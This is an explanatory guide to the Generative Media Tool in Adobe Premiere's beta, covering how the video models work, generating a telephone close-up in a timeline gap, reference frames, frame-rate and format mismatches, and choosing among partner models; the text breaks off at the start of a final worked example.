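# The Generative Media Tool in the Adobe Premiere beta

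## What the Generative Media Tool is and how it came to Premiere

The Generative Media Tool is a feature of Premiere, Adobe's video editing program. It makes short video clips and sound effects from written descriptions and places them straight into the edit. It reached users in July 2026 through Premiere's public beta. Digital Production published an early report, *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool*, on 13 July, and Adobe updated its *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ* a week later.

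To use the tool, an editor drags across an empty stretch of the timeline, types a description (one of Adobe's screenshots shows "close up of phone ringing") and chooses an AI model. The model runs in the cloud, so the tool needs an internet connection. The finished clip appears in the gap, where the editor can trim, move or delete it like any other clip.

### Timelines, tracks and betas

Editing software does not change the original recordings. In Premiere, an editor arranges pieces of them, called clips, on the timeline, where they sit in order from left to right on horizontal strips called tracks. A picture on a higher video track covers the one below it. Audio tracks play together, so dialogue, music and sound effects can be heard at the same time.

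A sequence is one edited programme in the timeline, with its own frame size, frame rate (the number of still pictures per second) and audio settings. A project often holds several sequences, such as a widescreen film and a vertical cut of it for phones. A video clip generated for one screen shape must be cropped or shown with black bars to fit another. A range is the stretch of a video or audio track that the editor marks with the new tool.

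The beta is the public test version of Premiere. Subscribers install it alongside the released version, and Adobe puts features there first to collect feedback. Menus, models and limits can change from month to month. Digital Production advised editors to try the tool on an unimportant project and track what it cost them.

### How a model turns a prompt into a clip

The models behind the tool compute new pictures from patterns in their training video rather than retrieving footage from a library. *How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026) explains the process for Runway, a company whose models were later added to the tool. During training, developers add increasing amounts of random noise to real video until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to predict the noise added at each step. To generate a video, the model reverses this process. An encoder first converts the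 prompt into numbers that represent its subject, setting, lighting and motion. The model then starts from pure noise, similar to the static on an untuned television, and removes a little at a time over dozens of steps, using the encoded prompt to guide each one. Rough shapes appear first, followed by detail. A model that works this way is called a diffusion model.

Generated video, unlike a still image, has to stay consistent from frame to frame. In a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, a jacket must keep the same buttons in all 120 frames. Diffusion models of this kind therefore process the entire sequence at once rather than frame by frame, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) explains, with Google's Veo 2 among its examples. A component called a transformer relates each frame to the others as the model removes noise. To save computation,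 the model works on a compressed mathematical representation, which a decoder then turns into ordinary video.

The editor can also supply an image, called a reference frame in Premiere, which is often a still from the edit. It specifies the look of a person or a room far more precisely than a sentence can. But the model predicts plausible pixels and has no plan of the real location, so whatever it shows from outside the frame is a guess. Digital Production's *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video* (2026) warns that a matching palette does not guarantee matching geography or continuity.

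Running the same prompt twice produces two different clips because each run starts from different noise. Software generates that noise from a number called a seed. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* explains the effect for still images from Firefly, Adobe's family of generative models. Firefly picks a random seed for each request, but a user who fixes the seed and keeps the prompt and settings the same gets the same image every time. For video, Adobe promises only "similar" clips from the same seed, prompt and settings, according to *Generate videos using text prompts*, the help page for the Firefly website.

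A bad result may be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the prompt was bad. Trying the same prompt again is reasonable, but each attempt uses generative credits, which come as a monthly allowance in an Adobe plan.

### The detour the tool was meant to remove

Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations*, which announced the general release that September, describes a problem with the old way of working. An editor who is deep in a cut finds that something is missing. Usually it is B-roll, the supplementary footage that covers a join or shows what a speaker is talking about, but sometimes it is a sound. The editor then has to leave the timeline and search libraries and websites for it.

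To generate a shot on a website, an editor had to leave Premiere, open a browser, choose a model, set the resolution and aspect ratio by hand, and write a prompt. The editor then waited for the clip, downloaded it, imported it into Premiere and placed it in the gap. Showing the model what the scene looked like meant first exporting a still and uploading it. If the clip was wrong, the editor had to repeat the whole process. Adobe's FAQ calls this a "manual export-import loop".

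Part of that loop was already unnecessary by the time the tool appeared. In June 2026 the Firefly website had a command that opened a finished clip directly in Premiere, and it already offered partner models, which are other companies' models available inside Adobe's applications. The tool mostly added ways to send information in the opposite direction, from Premiere to the model. Premiere sets the model's options to the nearest match for the sequence, and the editor can sample reference frames from the footage on the timeline without exporting anything.

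That is more convenient, but it doesn't improve the quality of the pictures. A working editor who tried the beta for the trade site ProVideo Coalition reported mixed results and found it difficult to get something truly useful, even with reference frames. The editor still thought the tool saved "a lot of headache", because the alternative was continual importing and exporting, and expected it to be most useful for placeholders and quick B-roll. Editors who are missing a shot can also still license footage, shoot it themselves, or recut the scene so that it no longer needs the shot.

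### What the July beta could make

The July version generated video and sound effects. For video, Adobe listed its own Firefly and three partner models: Kling, Luma and Google's Veo. Some editors might have fewer options, because availability depended on region and subscription plan, and Adobe had so far cleared some partner models only for individual customers while it reviewed them for business use. Sound effects came from a single Adobe model.

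Every video clip arrived in H.264, a heavily compressed format common on the web. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer would have preferred a professional format such as 10-bit ProRes, which keeps more colour information for later correction, but understood from a demonstration that much of this depends on the models and may be outside Adobe's control.

### From the 2024 preview to the timeline

Adobe had promised something similar more than two years earlier. On 15 April 2024, it previewed generative features for Premiere Pro, as the program was then called, and said they would arrive that year. One was Text to Video, which would produce new footage inside the editor from a typed prompt or reference images. Another, Generative Extend, would add frames to an existing clip. Adobe was still developing the Firefly video model that would run them.

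The same preview showed other companies' models working inside Premiere. Adobe called these "early explorations" and gave no date for them. In the demonstrations, models from OpenAI and Runway generated B-roll, and one from Pika Labs lengthened the end of a shot. Adobe kept the idea of using other companies' models, but none of these three companies was among the partners it named in July 2026. Runway was added that September, after it and Adobe had announced a multi-year partnership.

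Adobe opened Generative Extend to beta users on 14 October 2024 and described it as its first generative AI feature made by and for video professionals. Adobe's *Generate Video (beta) on Firefly Web App* (2024), published the same day, presented generating new footage from a prompt as a feature of the website. Digital Camera World's *Adobe opens up its generative AI video models in Premiere* pointed out that editors could not yet do this in Premiere itself. The Generative Media Tool later added that ability to Premiere.

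The first version of Generative Extend accepted only widescreen footage, in one of two frame sizes no larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels, at 12 to 30 frames per second, according to *Now in Beta*, a post on Adobe's user forum (Smit-Shah, 2024). Adobe released the tool to all Premiere Pro users on 2 April 2025 in version 25.2, adding support for vertical video and for 4K, which has roughly four times as many pixels as the beta's largest frame (Adobe, 2025). Version 26.5, in September 2026, extended support to footage of any shape at up to 60 frames per second.

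The length limits have not changed since the 2024 beta. At the release, PetaPixel's *Adobe Premiere Pro Update Adds 4K Generative Extend, New Search Panel* (2025) gave them as two seconds of picture and sound, or ten seconds of sound alone. Adobe lists the same limits on its current help page, which also asks for a source clip of at least two seconds for video and three for audio.

### Extending a clip and making a new one

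The two tools suit different gaps. They share a slot in Premiere's toolbar, and a long press switches between them, as ProVideo Coalition (2026) noted at the general release.

Suppose an interview subject finishes a sentence and looks down, but the camera stops half a second too soon. With Generative Extend, the editor drags the end of the clip outwards, and Premiere uploads a couple of seconds of the existing footage. ProVideo Coalition explained that the model works from this footage. The editor writes no prompt, and the new frames only have to continue the face, light and camera movement for a moment. If the result looks wrong, the editor can ask for another version or go back to the original.

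Suppose the subject mentions a telephone call, but nobody filmed a telephone. With no clip to extend, the editor can use the Generative Media Tool to fill an empty range from a prompt, adding reference frames if they want. The available length depends on the model. The model has far more freedom than when it extends a clip, so it can also get far more wrong. An extension has to match the adjacent frame, where a jump in colour or position would show at once. A new clip usually follows a cut, where viewers expect the picture to change, so small differences in colour or position may go unnoticed. But the model has to invent the telephone, the table and the room, and the room has to be one the subject could plausibly be sitting in.

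The two tools divide sound work in a similar way. Editors use the newer tool to create a sound that nobody recorded, and Generative Extend to prolong room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet location), ambience, or an effect that stops too early. Generative Extend will not continue speech, so an editor who extends a line of dialogue gets only the room tone behind it. Adobe also excluded music from Generative Extend, citing possible copyright problems.

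Two years of Generative Extend give some idea of how useful such features are in practice. Adobe's 2025 announcement quoted a creative director who called the Firefly video tools "transformative" for the studio's work. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer considers Generative Extend useful but had used it only a couple of times on real projects, when there was no better option, and expected many editors to use the Generative Media Tool in much the same way. Neither opinion is conclusive, but the reviewer had less reason to praise the tools than a customer quoted in a press release.

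### Releases after the July beta

The tool spent about eight weeks in beta before Adobe released it to all Premiere users. The dates below come from the September announcement and the release notes Adobe updated on 18 November 2026.

- 8 September 2026, version 26.5: general release of video and sound-effect generation. Adobe now named Runway among the partner models, beside Veo, Kling and Luma. Generators for music and for soundscapes (layers of ambience and effects matched to the picture) were available in the beta only.
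- Later in September 2026, versions 26.5.1 and 26.5.2: clearer information about generation and credit use, and a simpler notice about premium features, which only some Adobe plans include.
- November 2026, version 27.0: still images from a text prompt, and a Sync to Video button that aligns generated sound effects with the picture. Music and soundscapes moved from the beta into the released program.

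## Generating a video clip in a timeline gap

Suppose a woman at a kitchen table in a short drama hears the telephone and looks up, and in the next shot she lifts the receiver. The editor wants a four-second close-up of the ringing telephone between those shots, but nobody filmed one. The audience has already seen the phone, an old olive-green model with a dial, at the far end of the table, so the new clip has to show the same phone in the same room and light.

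### From an empty range to a clip

The steps below follow *How to Generate B-Roll and Sound Effects in Premiere Pro* (2026), in which the cloud-computer company Vagon summarizes Adobe's instructions for version 26.5. Some details come from ProVideo Coalition's test of the July beta.

1. Place the two shots in the sequence and leave four seconds of empty track between them. To cover part of an existing shot instead, use the empty space on the track above it.
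2. Select the Generative Media Tool in the Tools panel. If the button shows Generative Extend, hold it down and switch.
3. Drag across the gap, or double-click the empty space. The generative task bar, a floating panel with all the controls, opens beside the range.
4. Type the prompt.
5. Choose a model. The remaining options depend on this choice.
6. Check the settings. A model may offer a choice of resolution, aspect ratio, frame rate, duration and seed.
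7. Add reference frames, if the model accepts them.
8. Read the credit cost. It changes with the model and the settings, so check it last.
9. Generate the clip.
10. Play it together with the shots on either side, then trim it and correct its colour to fit.

The basic routine was still the same in November, according to a demonstration reported in Creative Bloq's *Adobe wants an AI agent to do your Premiere Pro editing* (2026).

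Before generating anything, the editor can move, trim and snap the range into place much like a clip, as Digital Production noted in September. It makes sense to do this first, because changing the length is free at this point. Playing the scene with the gap still black shows roughly whether four seconds is right. An editor who generates five seconds and then finds that the scene needs ten has to pay for another clip.

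### Building the prompt

The prompt in Adobe's screenshot, "close up of phone ringing", is a fair start for this scene, but it leaves out most details, including the kind of phone, the setting and the time of day. The result could be a smartphone on an office desk at night. The prompt also doesn't specify how a silent picture should show the ringing, such as with a lit screen or a shaking handset. The editor can add a phrase to the prompt for each of these details.

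| Added to the prompt | What it controls | Why this scene needs it |
|---|---|---|
| "an olive-green rotary telephone" | Subject | The audience saw this phone in the previous shot |
| "on a scratched pine kitchen table" | Setting | The table top fills much of a close-up |
| "the receiver trembles on its cradle" | Action | It makes the ringing visible and leaves the receiver down for the next shot |
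| "soft daylight from a window on the left" | Light | The window lights the woman from the same side |
| "seen from table height, filling most of the frame" | Framing | The shot needs to look clearly different from the wide view before it |
| "static camera" | Camera movement | The shots on either side don't move |
| "the kitchen is empty" | Continuity | A hand in this clip would make the woman reach for the phone twice |

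The full prompt then reads: "Close-up of an olive-green rotary telephone on a scratched pine kitchen table, seen from table height, filling most of the frame. The receiver trembles on its cradle as the phone rings. Soft daylight from a window on the left. Static camera. The kitchen is empty."

"Left" here means the left of the picture. If the editor wants to show the phone from the opposite side of the table, the window has to move to the right, or the light will appear to jump at the cut. Vagon advises deciding what the audience needs to learn from the shot before writing anything. In this case, they only need to learn that the phone is ringing and nobody has answered it yet.

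Details of the story are less useful. "She dreads this call" may matter a great deal to the scene, but the model doesn't have the rest of the film. According to Adobe's FAQ, the cloud models work from the typed prompt and any reference images or videos the user supplies, and Premiere adds the sequence's technical settings. Adobe's description of the clips as "context-aware" could suggest that the model also studies the surrounding edit, but an editor who supplies no reference frame should assume that it has no picture of the kitchen.

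### What reference frames fix and leave free

In the September release, the editor picks reference frames with an eyedropper. It can sample one or two frames from the timeline or from the Program Monitor, the window that plays the sequence, according to ProVideo Coalition (2026). The Program Monitor is probably easier for choosing an exact frame, because the editor can step through the shot and see each frame at full size. It also displays titles and colour corrections, so hiding any captions first keeps them out of the sample.

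Vagon lists three ways to use these pictures, and they do quite different jobs.

A first frame sets the composition, objects and light at the start of the clip. Only the prompt guides what happens after that, so the phone may tremble as requested, or the camera may drift towards the window.

The last frame before the gap is the wrong one to sample in the kitchen scene, because the clip would open on the woman at the table. The model would then continue the wide shot, perhaps moving in towards the phone, and the cut to a close-up would be lost. Sampling the previous shot's last frame makes sense when the editor wants that shot to continue. Even then, the same picture appears twice in a row, at the end of the old clip and the start of the new one, so the editor may need to trim a frame.

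To use a first frame for the phone, the editor needs a picture that already looks like the close-up, such as a photograph taken on set. Without one, the editor could enlarge the wide shot until the phone fills the Program Monitor and sample the result. But if the phone takes up only a quarter of the width of a 1920-pixel frame, the enlarged picture has just 480 pixels of real detail across its width, and the generated clip may look soft too.

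When the editor supplies the first and last frames, the model generates the motion between them. This suits a static shot with a damaged section in the middle, where the editor has a good frame on each side of the damage. It could also work for the telephone close-up if the editor had one still of the phone untouched and another with the woman's hand on the receiver. The hand would then end in the right place for the next shot, though the model would still determine its speed and path. Sampling frames from the two shots beside the gap would not produce a close-up, because the clip would start with the woman sitting and end with her lifting the receiver.

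General references guide the look of a subject or place without fixing the clip's first frame, so they suit this scene best. The editor can sample a frame of the wide shot that shows the phone clearly, and perhaps another that shows the table top, then describe the new angle in the prompt. The phone will match less closely, because no frame of the clip has to reproduce it exactly.

Vagon recommends sharp frames that show the subject's shape, surface and lighting, and warns against using conflicting references. Two frames of the kitchen, one shot in the morning and one after sunset, would conflict because the light is different. A second reference is worth adding only if it shows something the first one doesn't.

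Generated clips can also serve as references. Adobe's *Generate and edit content* explains that a dropper tool on the Firefly website takes reference images from earlier generations. In Premiere, a generated clip sits on the timeline like other footage, so the eyedropper should be able to sample it. If the first attempt shows the right phone but the camera wanders, the editor can use a good frame from it as the first frame of the next attempt. That frame sets the phone's initial appearance, so the prompt only has to describe the movement.

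### How Premiere matches the sequence

Each model offers a fixed set of resolutions and aspect ratios, so Premiere picks the nearest match, which may differ from the sequence's settings. ProVideo Coalition wrote in September that the clip has the right resolution and aspect ratio, but that is true only when the model offers the sequence's settings.

The kitchen scene is 1920 by 1080 pixels, so a model that offers 16:9 at 1080p matches it exactly. If the sequence were in 4K, at 3840 by 2160, and the model only went up to 1080p, the clip would have a quarter of the pixels, and the editor would have to double its width and height. A softly lit phone against a blurred background might still look fine, but the scratches on the table would look less crisp than in the surrounding shots.

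A model may not offer a clip shape that matches an unusual frame. For example, a social media version of the scene might be 1080 by 1350 pixels (4:5), while the model offers only widescreen, square and 9:16 vertical. Square is the nearest shape, but a 1080-pixel square clip must be enlarged by 25 per cent to fill the frame, which crops a fifth of its width. A 9:16 clip at 1080 by 1920 needs no enlargement but loses about 30 per cent of its height. The square clip is probably better for a telephone on a table, and the vertical one may be better for a standing person. It also helps to ask for looser framing in the prompt, because the crop will remove anything near the edge.

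The editor also needs to check which clip lengths the model offers. A five-second clip in a four-second gap leaves one second to trim, which is useful because the best moment rarely starts on the first frame. But if the gap is six seconds and the model offers only five or ten, the editor has to generate ten seconds at a higher cost or shorten the gap.

### A 24-frame clip in a 25-frame sequence

Frame rates cause a less obvious mismatch. The kitchen scene runs at 25 frames per second, the usual rate for European television. If the model offers 24 and 30, 24 is the closest. The four-second gap needs 4 × 25 = 100 frames, and a five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 5 × 24 = 120. The clip has more frames than the gap needs, and there are two ways to fill the gap with them.

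If the editor leaves the clip at its original speed, it supplies 24 frames per second but the timeline needs 25, so Premiere shows one frame twice each second. Over the four-second gap, the audience sees 96 different frames, four of them repeated.

The other way is to use the Interpret Footage command to make Premiere treat the file as if it had been made at 25 frames per second. Each frame then appears once, so the clip's 120 frames last 4.8 seconds instead of five, and everything in it happens about 4 per cent faster.

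| | At its own speed | Reinterpreted at 25 fps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole clip | 5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Pictures in the four-second gap | 96, with four shown twice | 100, each shown once |
| Left over for trimming | 1 second | 0.8 seconds |
| Speed of movement | Normal | About 4% fast |
| Likely fault | A slight hitch once a second | Movement a little too quick |

The repeated frames hardly matter in the telephone clip. The camera is still and the only movement is an irregular tremble, so nobody will notice a frame held for an extra twenty-fifth of a second. The editor can leave the clip alone. In a slow pan across the kitchen, a hitch every second can become obvious, because the eye follows steady movement and expects the next position. Reinterpreting the clip is the better choice in that case.

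A 4 per cent increase in speed is rarely noticeable. European broadcasters showed cinema films this way for decades, running 24 frames per second at 25. The increase becomes a problem when the movement has to keep time with something else, such as recorded speech or a clock's second hand. Vagon notes that some models can also generate sound with the picture. Unless the editor corrects the pitch, speeding up that sound by the same amount raises it by about 0.7 of a semitone, enough to put a musical note out of tune.

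Reinterpreting a clip changes the source item in the project, so the editor should do it before trimming. Premiere can also create in-between frames using its frame blending and optical flow settings. These can smooth out a pan, but they may smear the edges of moving objects, and generated clips often have odd edges already.

The same trick works badly with a clip made at 30 frames per second. Its 150 frames would last six seconds at 25 frames per second, and the action would run about 17 per cent slow, which looks like deliberate slow motion. If the clip plays at its original speed, Premiere drops five frames from every second to fit. That is normally the lesser fault, though a pan may still look uneven.

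### H.264 files, grading and compositing

At launch, the tool was limited to H.264 files in the MP4 container. For the telephone shot, this matters mainly in grading, when an editor or colourist adjusts colour and contrast so that the shots match. The generated phone may be slightly too yellow, or the daylight too warm beside the woman's face.

Ordinary H.264 files store 256 levels for each colour channel, while a 10-bit format, such as the ProRes that ProVideo Coalition's reviewer wanted, stores 1,024. They also record colour more coarsely than brightness, with one colour sample for every four pixels. A small correction to the phone's green will do no harm, but heavy brightening may break the smooth grey wall behind the phone into visible bands. Converting the file to ProRes before grading protects it from further compression but doesn't add levels the original lacked.

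Compositing, or combining parts of several pictures in one frame, is harder still. An ordinary H.264 file has no transparency, so the clip includes its background. To add a generated telephone to an existing shot, an editor would have to cut it out with a mask or by removing a plain background colour. The coarse colour information makes clean edges difficult, particularly around a thin, curly cord. It is usually easier to generate the whole close-up and cut to it.

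The models may be only part of the reason for the H.264 limit. Luma AI's *Check Your Settings Before Generating* shows that Luma, one of the partners, lets users of its own service choose standard dynamic range, high dynamic range, or high dynamic range with EXR export for video. High dynamic range keeps more detail in very bright and dark areas, and EXR is a high-precision image format that visual effects artists use. So at least one partner can deliver better files than Premiere received at launch, though perhaps not from every model it makes. For a shot that needs heavy grading, an editor may still have to generate the clip on a website, as before.

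The H.264 limit probably still applies. Adobe's September announcement and the two trade reports on that release mention no other format. No Film School's *Everything You Need to Know About Adobe Premiere 27.0* (2026) mostly covers colour, audio and effects in its highlights of the November version. This is weak evidence, but users can easily check by generating one short clip and looking at the file's properties.

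The format matters much less if the clip is temporary. Beier (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026*, suggests generating a shot of roughly the right length, showing the cut to the client, and then passing the approved timings to the camera, effects and sound teams. In the kitchen scene, the director could use a generated shot of the telephone to decide whether four seconds is enough and whether the low angle works before anyone goes back to film the real phone. Beier adds that someone has to remember to replace the placeholder.

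### Files, second attempts and handing over the project

Premiere stores the media files for generated clips in a generation folder on disk and lists the clips in the project's Generation history bin (a bin is a folder of clips within a project). Digital Production reported that by September users could also set the file location manually. On a shared production, it is best to choose a drive everyone can access before generating the first clip.

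The generation folder needs the same backup as the camera footage, even though it can look like a cache. Premiere can rebuild a deleted cache, but repeating the prompt for a deleted clip will normally produce a different telephone.

To try again, the editor clicks the AI badge on the clip. The task bar reopens with the original prompt, settings and reference frames. If the telephone in the first clip was right but the camera drifted, the editor can rewrite only the line about the camera, for example as "the camera is fixed on a tripod and does not move". Changing the model, the references and half the prompt at once may produce a better clip, but the editor won't know which change helped.

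If the model offers a seed, keeping it the same while changing one phrase in the prompt makes it more likely that any difference comes from that phrase. If the result was simply unlucky, only the seed needs to change. Vagon recommends leaving earlier attempts in the history, renaming the approved clip to fit the production's naming system, and keeping rejected versions out of the final delivery.

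The badge also works for a colleague who takes over the project. According to Digital Production, it reopens the task bar with the same prompt, settings and reference frames, so the colleague can see how the telephone shot was made. But a Premiere project file links to media and doesn't contain it. If the first editor sends only the project file, the colleague will see the clip's place in the cut and a warning that its file is missing. The first editor also has to send the generation folder or keep it on storage that both people can use. The colleague can then play and trim the shot like any other footage, but to generate a new version they need a plan that includes the same model and enough credits.

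## Choosing a video model

The choice of model affects the look of the telephone close-up. Each model also has its own clip lengths, frame sizes and rules about reference frames, and some models are unavailable to certain accounts.

### The models in the menu

For the July beta, Adobe named four families of video model but gave no version numbers. A screenshot that Digital Production published at the September release shows four of the versions in the menu. The 4 December 2026 edition of Adobe's list of partner models marks those that can generate video in Premiere.

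| Maker | July beta | September screenshot | December list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly | Firefly Video | Partner models only |
| Google | Veo | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1, Veo 3.1 Fast, Gemini Omni Flash |
| Kuaishou | Kling | Kling 3.0 | Kling 2.5 Turbo, 3.0 and 3.0 Omni |
| Luma AI | Luma | No version visible | Ray2, Ray3, Ray3.14, Ray3.14 HDR |
| Runway | Not named | Gen-4.5 | None for video |
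| ByteDance | Not named | Not visible | Seedance 2.0 |

It is unclear whether Premiere still offers Runway's Gen-4.5. The model appears in the September screenshot, but the December list includes it only for Firefly products. That list includes an older Runway model, Gen-4, for Premiere, but for still images. Adobe may have withdrawn Gen-4.5 or left out an entry. Adobe's 10 November list had no Premiere entries, two months after the tool's release, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the model was withdrawn. The menu in the editor's own copy of Premiere is a better guide.

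New models tend to reach the Firefly website first. In December the site had Kling 4.0 Omni and Seedance 2.5, which both make clips of up to 30 seconds. Kling also accepts ten keyframes (stills that fix the picture at chosen moments). Adobe listed neither model for Premiere, so an editor who needs an unbroken 20-second shot may still have to use the website.

### Four questions, in order

1. Do the account and the job allow this model?
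2. Can it make a clip of the right length and shape?
3. Does it accept the reference frames that the shot needs?
4. How good does the result look?

This order saves credits because the editor can mostly answer the first three questions by reading menus and asking the client, but answering the fourth takes paid attempts.

### Accounts, regions and clients

Adobe's July FAQ didn't list which models were unavailable on business plans pending review. Staff named several in replies on Adobe's user forum, although those threads are mostly about the Firefly website.

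In one of them, *Administrator cannot access Kling 3.0 despite active Firefly Premium credits*, teatr_7333 describes an error message that told the user to contact the administrator, who was the same person. Adobe replied that Kling 3.0 and Kling 3.0 Omni were not available to Teams accounts, a type of business plan, and that no administrator setting could change this. Seedance 2.0 has the same restriction. When FajarShalaa (2026) asked about that model in July in *为何用不了* (roughly, "Why can't I use it?"), an Adobe community manager replied that only individual accounts could use it.

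The menu may list models that the account can't use. In *AI video creation*, eloya88533841 (2026) complained of being refused only after choosing Kling, filling in all the settings and clicking Generate. On a business account, it is worth trying an unfamiliar model with a short, cheap clip before preparing reference frames.

On some enterprise plans, IT staff can also choose which models each employee may use. If a model is missing on such a plan, the company may have switched it off, and its administrator can check. But the reply about Kling suggests that an administrator can't enable a model that Adobe has closed to that type of account.

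Adobe also warns that the available partner models vary by country. It doesn't explain each case, but data law is probably part of the reason. To run Kling 3.0, Kling 3.0 Omni or Seedance 2.0, Adobe has to send the prompt and reference files to the Chinese company that developed the model. Adobe says these transfers comply with privacy law and with a US Justice Department rule on bulk data transfers.

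The same transfers may help explain the business reviews, but they can't fully explain them. Sarah353458864xzq (2026), in *Kling 2.5 appears in my Firefly video model dropdown*, learned in March that Kling 2.5 Turbo was also closed to Teams and Enterprise plans, and Adobe doesn't list that version among the models that require such a transfer.

When Kling 3.0 is missing from the models list, the cause may be the account type rather than the region. VikramSingh (2026), in *Kling 3.0 not showing up on the models list in India!*, suspected the country, but the answer marked as correct pointed to business accounts. Kling also kept failing for another user in the thread who had an individual plan, so account type doesn't explain every problem.

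The client may also have rules. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer expected editors on network series might be told not to use the tool at all. Other clients may accept Firefly but not partner models, because Adobe trains Firefly on licensed and public domain material. An editor should ask before generating even a placeholder, since a rule about sending footage to outside companies can apply to a reference frame that never appears in the finished film.

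### Length, shape and reference frames

Adobe's *Generate videos using partner models*, updated in August 2026, describes the options in the most detail. It covers the Firefly website, so most of the table below is unconfirmed for Premiere. The Firefly row is based on Adobe's *Generate videos using Firefly models*. A dash marks a value to look up in the task bar.

| Model | Clip length | Resolution | Aspect ratio | Fixed frames | Sound |
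|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly Video | – | 1080p available | – | First and last | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 720p, 1080p | 16:9, 9:16 | First and last | Optional |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Selectable | 720p | Selectable | First | Always on |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 5 s | 1080p | 16:9, 1:1, 9:16 | First, required | None listed |
| Kling 3.0 | Up to 15 s | 720p, 1080p | 16:9, 9:16 | First | Optional |
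| Luma Ray3 | 5 or 10 s | 360p to 1080p | Seven, from 21:9 to 9:21 | First and last | None listed |
| Luma Ray3.14 | 5 s | 720p, 1080p, 4K | Seven, from 21:9 to 9:21 | First and last | None listed |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 5, 8 or 10 s | 720p | 16:9 | First | None listed |

Every partner model in the table generates video at 24 frames per second by default. Switching between them won't fix the mismatch with the kitchen scene, which is at 25, unless Premiere offers a frame rate that the website doesn't.

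A few of these options appear in Premiere. One of Digital Production's September screenshots shows Kling selected in the task bar, with the video set to 1080p and 16:9 and a first frame attached. For the other models, the table is best used as a list of options to look for. If Premiere lacks an option that the shot needs, the editor can check the website for it.

The shapes a model offers can greatly affect how much of a clip is cropped. In the 4:5 social media version of the kitchen scene, a square clip had to lose a fifth of its width. Luma's models also offer 3:4, and a 3:4 clip scaled to the width of that frame loses only about 6 per cent of its height. Luma's Ray3.14 is the only model in the table with 4K, and its HDR version appears in Adobe's December list for Premiere. HDR costs more, so before using it for a whole scene, an editor should generate one clip and check that the file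 contains high dynamic range.

The website guide says a first frame is mandatory for both Kling 2.5 Turbo and Kling 3.0. That makes sense for 2.5 Turbo, which Adobe lists only for turning images into video. But Adobe also lists Kling 3.0 for text to video, so that requirement may be left over from the older instructions. When a model needs a first frame and the footage has no suitable one, Premiere 27.0 can generate a still, though this takes an additional generation.

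On the website, Veo 3.1 accepts up to three general references, but only for eight-second widescreen clips. Gemini Omni Flash accepts four. Kling 3.0 lets users save an "element", such as a character or an object, from a front view and up to three other angles. An element made from four photographs of the olive-green telephone could help keep the telephone consistent across several shots. Adobe documents this for the website, but ProVideo Coalition described only one or two sampled frames in Premiere.

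Adobe's product page for Seedance 2.0 describes combining image, audio, video and text references on the website, and uploading "a first frame or last frame image". That wording doesn't make clear whether one clip can have both a first and a last frame image.

### Judging quality before paying for it

ProVideo Coalition's reviewer thought the choice of models made the tool "infinitely more usable", but wanted a way to tell how one model might be better than another. Without that, editors learn the differences by using up credits.

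Adobe's list has a short description of each model, and some of these help. Adobe recommends Kling 2.5 Turbo for single shots, and Kling 3.0 for stories with several shots and recurring characters. But Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast have the same description, "Video generation for realistic motion and high-quality output", although one costs more than twice as much as the other. Ray3 and Ray3.14 also share a description.

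Adobe says it selects partner models based on demand, feasibility and quality. It measures quality with independent benchmarks and its own evaluations, which draw on user feedback. These are reasonable criteria for deciding which models to offer, but they don't help an editor choose one for a particular shot.

In a blind public ranking, visitors to a website see two clips that different models made from the same prompt, with the models' names hidden, and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the votes to calculate scores with the Elo system, which comes from chess. The expected split of votes between two models depends only on the difference between their scores. If one model is *d* points ahead, its expected share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 25 points means about 54 votes in 100. A lead of 100 points means about 64, so voters would still prefer the other model's clip about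 a third of the time.

Rankings are of limited help in choosing a model, as Runway Gen-4.5 shows. In December 2025 it was first, with 1,247 points, in the text-to-video ranking run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to TestingCatalog's *Runway unveils Gen-4.5 video generation model that tops Video Arena*. That result is now a year old and a poor guide to how the model compares with newer rivals. Even if it still leads, the version on Adobe's website is limited to widescreen clips at 720p and doesn't accept a last frame. Adobe's *Generate videos using Runway video generation models* confirms that users can't change the aspect ratio or resolution in Firefly's own video editor either.

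A more basic problem with using such votes to choose a shot for an edit is that voters see each clip alone. Deep contrast, saturated colour and a sweeping camera may well win votes, but beside the soft daylight of the kitchen they would make the telephone look as if it came from an advertisement. A text-to-video vote also can't measure how closely a model follows a reference frame, because the models don't receive one. And the score averages results across many subjects, so a model that excels at crowds and landscapes could still be mediocre at telephones.

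The editor can learn more from a small trial in the sequence itself. They can take the two models that pass the first three questions most easily, give them the same prompt and references, and place the results in the gap on separate tracks. It's better to generate two clips from each model, since a single good result may be luck. It also helps to play each clip with the shots on either side, and to have someone else choose between the clips without knowing which model made them.

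### A vertical clip for social media

Suppose the producers of the kitchen drama want a vertical trailer, 1080 by 1920 pixels, with six seconds of the ringing telephone. The editor uses a Teams account.

Kling and Seedance aren't available on this account, unless Adobe has opened them to business plans since those forum replies. Gen-4.5 can't make video in the right shape. Ray3.14 can, but its clips stop at five seconds. Veo 3.1 can make six or eight seconds, and Ray3 can make ten. A six-second clip would fit exactly, but an eight-second clip has two spare seconds, which allows a choice of the best part. Veo 3.1 at eight seconds therefore looks like the best option so far.

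Reference frames complicate this, because the telephone should be recognisable from the film and Veo's general references work only in widescreen. The editor could instead supply a vertical first frame, perhaps a photograph from the set cropped to 9:16. Ray3 would accept the same picture, so the editor can compare the two models fairly. The best place to judge the results is on a phone, where most of the audience will see them.

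The editor can also get round the restriction by generating a widescreen clip with general references and cropping it. A 9:16 crop from a 1920 by 1080 picture keeps only 32 per cent of its width, and the editor must then enlarge it by 78 per cent. The result might be good enough for a rough cut, but the scratches on the pine table would look soft.

Kling 3.0 would also be a candidate on an individual account. It makes vertical clips, and the website has a slider for setting any length up to 15 seconds, so an editor could request seven seconds and pay for less unused footage.

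### An insert between two given frames

The other shot is the four-second widescreen insert from the film itself. The editor has one still of the telephone untouched and another with the woman's hand on the receiver, and the clip must begin on the first and end on the second. This time the editor has an individual account, and the director has approved partner models.

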